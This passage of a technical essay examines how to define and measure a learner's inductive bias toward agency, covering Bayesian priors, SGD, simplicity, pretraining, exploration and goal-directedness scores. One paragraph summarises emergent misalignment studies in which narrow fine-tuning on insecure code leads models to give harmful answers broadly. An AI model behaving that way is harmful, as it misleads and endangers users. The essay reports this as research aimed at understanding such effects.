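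This distinction lets them defend standard methods against a sceptical reading of the theorems, on which minimising training errors is no better justified than maximising them. A data-only algorithm has a built-in bias, and nobody can show that this bias suits every task, whereas a model-dependent algorithm takes its bias from the model the user supplies. It is reasonable to ask that a model-dependent algorithm do as well as possible with whichever model it is given. Learning theory offers guarantees of this kind for minimising training errors, but not for maximising them.

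The same distinction applies to claims about agency, because people often attribute biases to methods that are not complete learners. It makes little sense to ask whether Bayes's rule favours agency, because the answer depends on the prior. The question is similar for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which cannot return anything until someone supplies an architecture, starting weights and a loss function. Its effect on agency could differ between architectures, so a claim about SGD in general would have to hold across the architectures people use with it.

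A learner, as defined here, already has all these parts and needs only data and a random seed. It must therefore have some inductive bias, though not necessarily one about agency.

### When the two definitions agree

The fit-relative and data-independent definitions are easiest to compare for an idealized Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability $P(h)$ for each hypothesis and returns each one with its posterior probability, $P(h \mid D)$. By Bayes's rule, the odds between an agentic hypothesis $h$ and a non-agentic hypothesis $g$ are

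$$\frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h)}{P(D \mid g)} \cdot \frac{P(h)}{P(g)}$$

If $h$ and $g$ fit a dataset equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds after training equal the prior odds. Training on any such dataset therefore leaves the learner's preference between the two unchanged. Mingard and colleagues make the same point about networks: among functions that fit a fixed training set perfectly, all the variation in posterior probability comes from the prior.

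However, agency is a property of a whole class of hypotheses, and the result does not hold for classes. An example with invented priors has four hypotheses. The agentic ones, $h_1$ and $h_2$, have priors of 0.10 and 0.30, and the non-agentic ones, $g_1$ and $g_2$, have priors of 0.40 and 0.20.

| Hypotheses that fit the data | Agentic weight | Non-agentic weight | Odds of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
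| All four (no data yet) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 to 3 |
| $h_1$ and $g_1$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 to 4 |
| $h_2$ and $g_2$ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 to 2 |

The learner is the same in every row. If the reference measure weights the four hypotheses equally, the neutral odds are even in each row, so the learner has a bias away from agency on the second row's data and toward it on the third's. Both results are correct, because the learner has a fixed preference between any two hypotheses and the data determine which of those preferences affect the result.

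A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let $V$ be the set of hypotheses that fit the data perfectly. Then

$$\text{odds of agency after training} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(V \mid \text{agentic})}{P(V \mid \text{non-agentic})}$$

The last fraction is the share of the agentic class's prior weight that remains after the data, divided by the same share for the non-agentic class. In the second row, a quarter of the agentic weight remains (0.10 of 0.40) and two thirds of the non-agentic weight (0.40 of 0.60). The fraction is therefore 0.375, which changes the odds of agency from 2 to 3 to 1 to 4. The odds stay at their prior value only if the data remove the same proportion of each class's weight.

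A condition on the learner, instead of the data, can also make the fit-relative bias the same on every ambiguous dataset. Suppose the learner's prior is the reference measure with the weight of every agentic hypothesis scaled up by the same factor $c$, then normalized. Whichever hypotheses survive, the odds of agency are $c$ times the reference odds, so $B_\mu = \log c$. Such a learner has a bias toward agency in the fullest sense, since one number describes it on all ambiguous data. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a real network, which might well represent "move toward the bright thing" easily and "save fuel now for a longer trip later" only with difficulty, although both are goals.

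If the reference measure is the learner's own prior, $c$ is 1 and a Bayesian learner has zero bias on every dataset, however strongly its prior favours goals.

### Whether training resembles a Bayesian learner

People train networks by adjusting the weights step by step, not by drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed, informally, that SGD still samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. They reasoned that if some functions take up vastly more of weight space than others, an optimizer is much more likely to find them, even if it does not sample exactly at random.

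Mingard and colleagues tested this by comparing how often training found each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability, which they estimated with an approximation suited to very wide networks. The two agreed well across several architectures, several variants of SGD, and small tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and classifying film reviews. Posterior probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training almost always found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. The researchers concluded that the function prior, not SGD, is the main reason these networks generalize.

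They also found that changing the optimizer or the batch size (the number of examples in each update) shifted the probabilities slightly. They call these shifts second-order differences. The probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a shift that is slight on that scale can still matter a good deal for agency. The invented corridor learners, for example, had odds ratios of 6, which is less than one order of magnitude. So the function prior may roughly predict which functions training finds, but not which of two learners more often returns a goal-pursuing one.

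Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, asked how much of the initial bias survives training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on photographs in ten categories, and varied the scale of the random starting weights across 25 settings, with ten runs at each. They call the gap between the best and worst average results "initialization memory", which is zero if the starting scale makes no difference to the finished network.

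| Training method (128 images per update) | Gap in test accuracy across starting scales |
|---|---|
| SGD with a low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam, AdamW and Muon, same learning rate | 4.0 to 4.7 points |
| SGD with a well-tuned recipe | 0.0 points |

The low-rate SGD networks all reached more than 99.5 percent accuracy on their training images, but average accuracy on new images fell from about 85 percent with the smallest starting weights to under 59 percent with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. The well-tuned recipe used a learning rate 100 times higher, momentum, altered copies of the training images, and weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. It gave the best test accuracy in the study, 94.2 percent.

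Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $y$ as $abx$. Only the product $ab$ affects the fit. If training moves in extremely small steps, the quantity $a^2 - b^2$ never changes, so a run that starts with unbalanced weights ends with unbalanced weights. Weight decay makes the imbalance shrink exponentially. Larger steps and the randomness of small batches also shrink it, but more slowly. The accumulated effect of these forces erases the influence of the starting weights, which explains why training for longer at a low rate did so little.

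The paper interprets the 26.5-point gap as initial bias that survived training, but the gap may not reflect a difference in the prior over functions. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output, so multiplying the starting weights by ten should barely change which function an untrained network computes. If so, the prior is nearly the same at every scale, and a Bayesian learner would have reached nearly the same accuracy each time. The gap would then be evidence that SGD with a low learning rate does not behave like a Bayesian learner.

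A gap of zero also doesn't show that training has erased the architecture's preferences. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the starting weights in that comparison, so the runs could all have ended with the same strong preference. They also measured accuracy, and networks with equal accuracy can differ in how often they pursue goals. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to use $\pi_A$ to predict what a trained network will be like, because the optimizer settings can matter a great deal even when every run fits its training data.

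### Simplicity as the general bias

If learners have one broad preference before they see data, the leading candidate is simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found this preference in the function prior, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues for it more generally. Some bias has to come from outside the data. Success on earlier problems isn't enough to justify a bias, because working out which biases succeed is itself a learning problem, and the no-free-lunch result applies to it too.

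The bias that paper recommends is a version of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible predictor and mixes all their predictions, with a weight $w_i$ for predictor $\nu_i$ that halves with each extra bit of program length. The mixture, $\xi$, gives any data $x$ at least $w_i$ times the probability that $\nu_i$ does, which puts a limit on how much better any single predictor can do:

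$$\log_2 \frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

If a 100-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture's total loss is at most about 100 bits greater than the program's, no matter how long the data is. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the mixture's defenders present it as an ideal that practical learners might approximate.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects the ideal to weight decay. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision $\delta$. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. As $K(f)$ grows, the smallest weights that can compute $f$ satisfy

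$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\lVert \theta \rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The left side measures the total size of the weights, and the symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. A training method that found the smallest possible weights would therefore favour functions with short programs. Musat proves this only for the best possible solution, which training may not find. The paper's early results on random weights are mostly negative. As networks grow without limit, with every weight drawn independently, either small total weights become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces any output. The theorem supports a simplicity bias that comes from penalizing large weights, but not one that comes from the function prior.

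Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that "simplicity" explains much here. Classical learning theory includes a proof that limiting the class of hypotheses keeps performance on new data close to performance on the training data. The three philosophers know of no comparable theorem for the newer accounts, which appeal to the simplicity of individual hypotheses. They also argue that an individual hypothesis has no fixed degree of simplicity, because its description can be short in one language and long in another. Counting parameters doesn't help, because the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one, yet with the right $\alpha$ they can reproduce any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably chosen points. In their view, calling an assumption about the data "simplicity" makes a substantive claim look like a familiar principle of good method.

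Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that every predictor has a simplicity bias by some measure, because every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. Solomonoff's theory does not settle which measure is right. It allows infinitely many universal programming languages, and the probabilities that two of them assign to a given sequence can differ by any factor. Sterkenburg therefore sees little value in describing the function prior of neural networks as an approximation to "the" universal prior, and recommends asking which kinds of data suit networks' particular bias.

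*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concedes that any prior can be described as a simplicity bias. It therefore measures program length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to, including programming languages, software and stored data. This is an improvement because people can examine what a learner has access to. But it also means that a hypothesis is simple only relative to a particular learner.

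### Whether goal-pursuing hypotheses are simple

Neither side of this debate has established whether agentic hypotheses are simple. In an invented example, one programming language has short commands for moving left and right, so "always go right" takes 10 bits and "go to the lamp" takes 12. Solomonoff's weights then favour the goalless rule by 4 to 1. A second language has a built-in command for approaching an object, which swaps the two lengths and reverses the odds. The lengths in the two languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but such a program could easily be hundreds of bits long, far more than the two-bit difference in this example.

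Hubinger and colleagues argue that search can be simpler than a long list of memorized responses, but this does not settle the question either. The alternative to a goal-pursuing hypothesis may be a short rule of thumb, such as "always go right", which needs neither search nor a goal. Which is shorter depends on the task and on whether the learner already has the parts needed to build a search.

Even a clear answer for one hypothesis would not give an answer for the whole class. A simplicity prior could give a large weight to one simple goal and tiny weights to thousands of elaborate ones. If the data then ruled out the simple goal but not a simple goalless rule, the odds of agency would fall sharply, as they did when the data left only $h_1$ and $g_1$.

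A learner's bias also depends on its starting point. An untrained network may have little more than basic computing operations to build on, so a plan might take a long program to describe. A network already trained on human writing may have ways to represent plans and intentions, so the same plan could be much simpler for it to describe.

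## Where the learner ends and the data begins

Both definitions of bias assume that the learner can be separated from the data. This is difficult for a network that has already learned from human writing, because the network is the learner in any further training, but its weights already reflect the earlier data.

### Pretrained models

Developers usually train a language model in stages, with pretraining on a huge body of text first and fine-tuning on a smaller, more specific dataset afterwards. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, write an optimizer $\mathcal{A}$ as a function that takes a dataset, a number of steps and some starting weights, and returns new weights. Leaving out the number of steps, two stages of training are

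$$\theta_1 = \mathcal{A}(D_0, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \mathcal{A}(D_1, \theta_1)$$

A learner includes its initial weights, so the learner in the second stage includes $\theta_1$ and whatever the network learned from $D_0$. Suppose a robot trained on human writing and then on the ambiguous corridor episodes follows the lamp more often than a robot trained on the same episodes from random weights. If the experiment covers both stages, the writing counts as data, and the difference is an effect of that data. If it covers only the corridor stage, both robots had the same data, so the difference is a bias. Anyone claiming a bias therefore has to state which weights the learner starts from and whether the earlier training counts as part of the learner or part of the data.

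Some researchers use this ambiguity on purpose. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) pretrained a network on an artificial language with a single structural rule, then treated that rule as the network's inductive bias when it later learned English, Japanese or Basque.

Emergent misalignment is an example closer to AI safety. Fine-tuning a well-behaved model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect depends on the fine-tuning data, since it largely disappears when the same code is labelled as material for a security course. It also depends on the starting model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's internal activations that existed before the bad fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7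 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model without any bad fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4 percent.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation across questions in its misalignment scores after fine-tuning. They add that the scores differed noticeably between fine-tuning datasets, so the earlier model did not fully determine them. Misalignment is not agency, but a goal-directed habit could also come partly from the earlier model and partly from the data.

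### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a way to measure the bias that a pretrained model brings to new data. They treat the model as a learning algorithm that takes a small dataset and, after fine-tuning on it, returns a prediction function. Their "inductive bias probe" tests whether these functions follow a world model, meaning a structure that the researchers specify in advance. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves, and the world model is the rule that turns the list into a board position. Different lists can lead to the same position.

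For Othello, the probe works as follows:

1. Toss a coin to label each board position 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 examples with those labels. Repeat this to make 100 datasets.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
3. Have every copy label the same set of new move lists.
4. Compare the labels that each copy gives to pairs of lists.

The labels are random, so a dataset usually leaves the right label for a new position open, and the probe does not measure accuracy. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the label that the copy trained on $D$ gives to list $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the position that $x$ leads to. The two scores are

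$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\,\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\,]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr[\,\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\,]$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same label to lists that lead to the same position, and D-IB is high if it tends to give different labels to lists that lead to different positions. Both are necessary because a model that labelled every list 0 would have a perfect R-IB. The published scores are on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

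Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on untrained networks, and on a simpler world in which a walker steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of five positions. These are the results for three of their five architectures:

| Network | R-IB, line | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
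| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line, pretraining raised R-IB for all five architectures. In Othello, it raised R-IB for every architecture except the transformer but lowered D-IB for all five, so the pretrained models more often treated different positions as alike. Further tests suggested that they were grouping positions with the same legal next moves, which makes sense because pretraining had only required them to predict moves.

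A model can predict very well without acquiring the bias one might expect. One transformer learned to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly from 10 million simulated sequences, but it did not extrapolate according to Newtonian mechanics when fine-tuned on new quantities. After it was fine-tuned on gravitational force, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

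A probe for agency could follow the same steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 small datasets shows a robot heading for an object that never moves. The object has to vary across datasets, for example from a lamp to a door to a ringing bell, to rule out a reflex that steers toward light. Both "go to the object" and "repeat this route" fit each dataset. We fine-tune a fresh copy of a pretrained network on each dataset, then move the object, and find that 70 copies follow it, compared with 15 of 100 copies that started from random weights. In this example, pretraining multiplied the odds of a goal-pursuing solution by about 13.

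Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a world model someone has already specified. An agency probe would likewise miss any kind of goal its designers had not thought of. It would also measure the effect of pretraining as a whole, so the 13-fold increase could come from the plans people describe in the text or from how the architecture learns from any text.

### Learners that gather their own data

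In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Its policy, the rule it currently uses to choose actions, affects which situations it encounters, so two learners in the same environment can collect different data. Suppose the corridor has a switch that moves the lamp to the left-hand end. A learner that tries many random moves will sometimes press the switch, and its data will then include episodes in which "always go right" fails. A learner that explores less may never press it, so its data will still fit both "always go right" and "go to the lamp". If only the first learner learns to follow the lamp, we can't tell whether the two prefer different hypotheses or had different evidence.

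An obvious remedy is to record one learner's experience and train the other on the recording. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with a design based on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein. In the experiment, two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movements producing it developed adequate vision. In the "tandem" version, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its play. A passive agent learns from the same batches of recorded play, in the same order, without playing during training. The two agents have the same architecture and algorithm and differ only in their starting weights.

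The passive agent generally did much worse. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the performance gap mainly to actions that the active agent rarely takes, so the recording contains little evidence about them. If the active agent overrates such an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and corrects its estimate. The passive agent can make the same mistake and never correct it. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's training data came from its own experience, and closed when half did.

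A stricter test also removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers copied a partly trained agent, stopped training the original, and trained the copy on the original's continued play. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though its data came from the same policy it had started with.

Later work has found the same effect in other settings. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports a significant gap even when the passive agent supplies 10 percent of the shared data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the gap in experiments on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. The gap mostly disappeared when the recording came from an agent rewarded for exploring, because the recording then covered more of the situations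 a passive learner might get into. Letting passive learners collect a little data of their own, about 6 percent on average, also restored performance.

A recording fixes the data, but it suits the learner that made it. If learner 2 trains on learner 1's recording and seeks the lamp less often than learner 1 does, the reason may be only that learner 2 didn't gather the data itself. A fairer test would also train a fresh copy of learner 1 on the recording. Ostrovski and colleagues did much the same when they trained a different algorithm, QR-DQN, on a standard agent's recorded play, and it did significantly better in some games and worse in others. Any such comparison should state whose policy gathered the data and how much each learner added. If the comparison fixes only the environment, exploration counts as part of the learner, and the result reflects exploration as well as any preference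 among hypotheses.

An effect of the training data can look like a property of the learning algorithm. Language models tend to lose fewer of their existing abilities under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, where they imitate answers from a fixed set. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) traced this difference to the data. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point made little difference in most cases. The benefit came from training the model on answers it had recently produced itself. Supervised fine-tuning gained much of the same benefit when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data. If models trained by reinforcement learning turned out to be more goal-directed, researchers would need to rule out the same explanation.

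### Loss, order, augmentation and tokenization

The loss function, which measures the network's errors, is part of the learner here. In the corridor example, the record of whether the robot reached the lamp is data, and the formula that turns this record into weight changes is part of the learner.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. To predict orbits, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a network to pick the right one. Liu and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the coordinates as numbers, with a loss based on squared distance, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. When the network could use 100 past positions, its activations encoded the geometry of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of orbits. When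 it could use only the last two, they encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly, as in Newton's.

The limit of two positions could belong to the network, which then has no access to older positions, or to the data, which then consists of shorter examples. The added noise could also belong to either. The safest course is to name the raw data, here the simulated orbits, and list every step between them and the network.

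The order of the examples is part of the learner if a random seed shuffles them. If someone puts the easy examples first, the order could count either as part of the learner's training schedule or as a feature of the dataset. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is an extreme case, since we could describe it as a single run on one dataset that begins with all the pretraining text.

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, and in the corridor it can completely change the result. Suppose learner 1, which sought the lamp in 60 of 100 runs, now also trains on a copy of every episode with left and right swapped. These mirrored episodes rule out "always go right", so all 100 runs return "go to the lamp". If the mirrored episodes count as data, the data is no longer ambiguous and there is no bias to measure. If mirroring counts as part of the learner, the data is as ambiguous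 as before, and the learner has the strongest bias toward agency that the measure allows.

Most tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces that a language model reads, are themselves trained, so they bring in earlier data again. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*, the common typo "teh" is more likely to get its own token if the tokenizer learned from web pages than from carefully edited text. A tokenizer can also impose a restriction bias. The one for the language model T5 cannot represent curly braces, so T5 is poorly suited to many programming languages.

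Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text for a tokenizer that splits text into single bytes, but 471 gigabytes for Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer. "The same data" can therefore mean the same number of tokens or the same text. They kept the number of tokens equal because equal amounts of text would have required different numbers of training steps, and they checked this choice by training four models on equal amounts of text.

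The tokenizer's training data matters too. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 54 tokenizers, reports that leaving a language out of that data worsens the model's predictions in that language, and more so when the model is trained on little text in it. Anyone who claims to have held the data fixed should therefore specify the tokenizer and whether the fixed quantity is text or tokens.

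### Training data in disguise

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", an idea they credit to Max Welling. More data can make up for a weak bias, and a good bias can reduce the data needed, perhaps exponentially, though its advantage may shrink when the dataset is very large. Their list of biases includes pretraining, which is training on earlier data.

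Researchers have measured some of these exchange rates. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, trained image classifiers with and without augmentation on datasets of many sizes. If $f_{\text{aug}}(x)$ is the accuracy with $x$ images plus augmentation, and $f_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the accuracy with $x$ images alone, then the augmentation is worth

$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(f_{\text{aug}}(x)) - x$$

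extra images. With 50,000 real images, a varied mix of distortions was worth about 100,000 more. Its value then fell quickly as the number of real images grew, while simple mirroring was worth less at first but went on helping up to about 350,000 images.

Hu and colleagues measured a similar rate for language by training models on strings of brackets before ordinary text. In their worked example, 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text give the same loss as 10,000 steps on text alone, so each bracket step replaces eight text steps. In an actual run with a billion-parameter model, starting with brackets saved 33 percent of the tokens.

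If bias and data are interchangeable, the line between them might be only a convention. For an idealized Bayesian learner, it is. Suppose the learner receives dataset $D_0$ and then $D_1$, and each hypothesis treats the two as independent. The log-odds between an agentic hypothesis $h$ and a non-agentic hypothesis $g$ are a sum of three terms:

$$\log\frac{P(h \mid D_0, D_1)}{P(g \mid D_0, D_1)} = \log\frac{P(h)}{P(g)} + \log\frac{P(D_0 \mid h)}{P(D_0 \mid g)} + \log\frac{P(D_1 \mid h)}{P(D_1 \mid g)}$$

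We can count the middle term as evidence from the data or as part of the prior that the learner brings to $D_1$. The total is the same either way, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one description.

With real networks, the exchange is less complete. When Geiping and colleagues tested their classifiers on corrupted images, some augmentations helped more than any number of extra ordinary images, so no finite exchange rate existed. Building mirror symmetry into the architecture and training on mirrored images also had different effects, and their values changed in opposite directions as the dataset grew. An exchange rate also holds only for the quantity used to measure it. In Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter comparison, the model that started with brackets matched the other's loss but did better on tests of grammar. Two models could likewise match in loss but differ in agency.

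Even if the line between learner and data is purely conventional, we can make definite comparisons once someone has stated where it is. Adding mirrored episodes raised learner 1's lamp-seeking from 60 runs to 100, whether we count mirroring as part of the learner or part of the data. People who draw the line differently can agree on the size and cause of this change and disagree only about whether to call it bias. A claim that some percentage of a system's agency comes from the learner is less secure, because moving the line can change the percentage even though the system stays the same.

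## How to score a trained system for agency

Measuring either kind of bias requires a test for agency, and the only example so far has been moving the lamp. More general tests involve predicting a system's behaviour, changing the consequences of its actions, or examining its internals. These tests can give different results for the same robot, and how someone sets up a test can determine, before any training, whether a learner will look biased.

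### Goal or fixed rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this idea into a calculation. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the theory that the stone wants to reach the ground, because that theory doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. But for the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights, even though the network can play well without searching ahead.

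The input to the test is a record of what a system observed and did. One family of explanations, the devices, consists of rules that map observations to actions. The other, the agents, consists of goals, each pursued with some rate of error. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the average probabilities that the two families give to the recorded actions. If both families start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

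Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device when the system ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 900 to one in favour of an agent when it went straight to a balloon. The system still counted as an agent when it took a roundabout route of 66 steps where 36 would have been enough.

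The corridor gives a simpler calculation if each episode consists of one move and the only possible goal is the lamp. With two possible moves, both families use the same expression for the probability of a record of $T$ moves, $k$ of which are of a given kind:

$$f(T, k) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

For the agent family, we use it once, counting moves toward the lamp. For the device family, we use it separately for each lamp position, counting moves to the right, and multiply the results.

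Suppose we test each robot in 20 episodes, ten with the lamp at each end. For "go to the lamp", $M_g$ is $f(20, 20)$, or 1/21, and $M_d$ is 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121, so the probability that the robot is an agent is 85 percent. "Always go right" reaches the lamp only ten times, so $M_g$ falls to about one in 3.9 million while $M_d$ stays at 1/121, and the probability falls to 0.003 percent.

If the lamp is on the right in all 20 episodes, as in training, both families assign a probability of 1/21 to each robot's behavior, so the probability that either robot is an agent is exactly 50 percent.

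### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success at $U$, they find the policy that reaches that level while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. These policies form the set $\Pi_U$. The score for a system with policy $\pi$ is how much better the best of them predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does:

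$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|} \right) \right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|D|$ is the number of options. In their example, a mouse that moves toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. The second score is the natural logarithm of 2, the highest possible for one decision between two options.

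For a corridor robot that makes one move and reaches the lamp in a share $r$ of episodes, the formula reduces to

$$\text{MEG} = \ln 2 + r \ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

When nobody knows the system's goal, MEG can instead take the best score over all utility functions of some chosen "target" variable. In the corridor, the target could be whether the robot reaches the lamp or which end it reaches. The choice matters a great deal:

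| Lamp's position | "Go to the lamp", target: lamp | "Always go right", target: lamp | "Go to the lamp", target: end | "Always go right", target: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left half the time | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, changing the target swaps the two robots' scores. The last row looks odd because "always go right" gets the maximum score with the lamp as target, even though it never reaches a lamp on the left. Under MEG, avoiding something as reliably as possible counts as no less goal-directed than seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would give this robot −0.69. That correction works when the goal is known; otherwise, the lamp has to appear at both ends during the test.

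The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a grid world with a cliff, widening the goal from one square to four lowered the best policy's score for that goal from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have done well by accident. When a neural network searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, since the policy still headed for the nearest squares. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't show that a system is more goal-directed.

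Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures fail to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. If a faulty wheel makes a robot miss the lamp one time in five, the robot's score falls from 0.69 to 0.19, although its goal may be the same. A learner that returns clumsy robots would then seem less biased toward agency. As a remedy, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed first measuring what a system can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could manage.

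### Why training inputs are not enough

The 50 percent result and the top row of the MEG table have the same explanation. A behavioural score is a function of the inputs a system received and the outputs it gave:

$$s(h) = F\big(\{(x, h(x)) : x \in X\}\big)$$

If two hypotheses agree on every input in $X$, their records are identical, so any formula for $F$ gives them the same score.

Under the fit-relative definition, if the tolerance is zero and each input has one correct answer, every hypothesis in the version space gives the same outputs on the training inputs. If a test uses only those outputs, either all the hypotheses pass or none do, so the bias is undefined for every learner. To measure a bias, the test must include inputs on which the fitting hypotheses disagree, or measure something other than behaviour.

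When a system is tested on new inputs, its score depends on which inputs the evaluator chooses. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early decision leads them into different parts of an environment. With the lamp as target, a robot that always goes right scores 0.37 if the lamp is on the left in one test episode out of ten, but 0 if it is there in half of them.

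### The prior inside the test

A prediction test also has a prior over goals and rules, and this prior can decide the result. The table shows the probability that the system is an agent, given the same 20 balanced episodes, under three versions of the test. If a family includes two kinds of explanation, each kind gets half of the family's weight.

| Possible goals | Possible fixed rules | "Go to the lamp" | "Always go right" |
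|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | A move for each lamp position | 85% | 0.003% |
| Lamp or right-hand end | A move for each lamp position | 74% | 74% |
| Lamp or right-hand end | The same, or one move for all positions | 85% | 46% |

Adding a single goal to the list raises the probability that "always go right" is an agent from almost zero to 74 percent. Adding a simpler kind of rule brings it back below 50 percent.

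The same thing happened in one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, in which a system headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. If agents could have only one goal, the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to one. If agents could change goals along the way, the odds favoured an agent by hundreds of trillions to one. The researchers also considered penalizing devices for their computing time. Because the model doesn't penalize agents for the computing time their planning takes, almost anything might then look like an agent, so they suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. That may be sensible, but someone then has to tune the balance between agents and devices.

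This prior is easy to mistake for the learner's bias. Suppose a learner returns "always go right" in all 100 runs, and a robot counts as an agent if its probability of being one is above 50 percent. All 100 robots pass the second version of the test because that version includes the right-hand end among the goals. Someone who reported only that figure might wrongly conclude that the learner strongly favours agency.

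The reference measure, $\mu$, caused less trouble than the prior inside the test because $\mu$ cancels when we compare two learners. The prior still affects the comparison because it determines which robots count as agents.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues object to judging a system only by what it actually does, because behaviour can suit a goal by accident, as in their example of the rock in the pipe. They turn their definition of agency into an experiment that changes the consequences of a system's actions.

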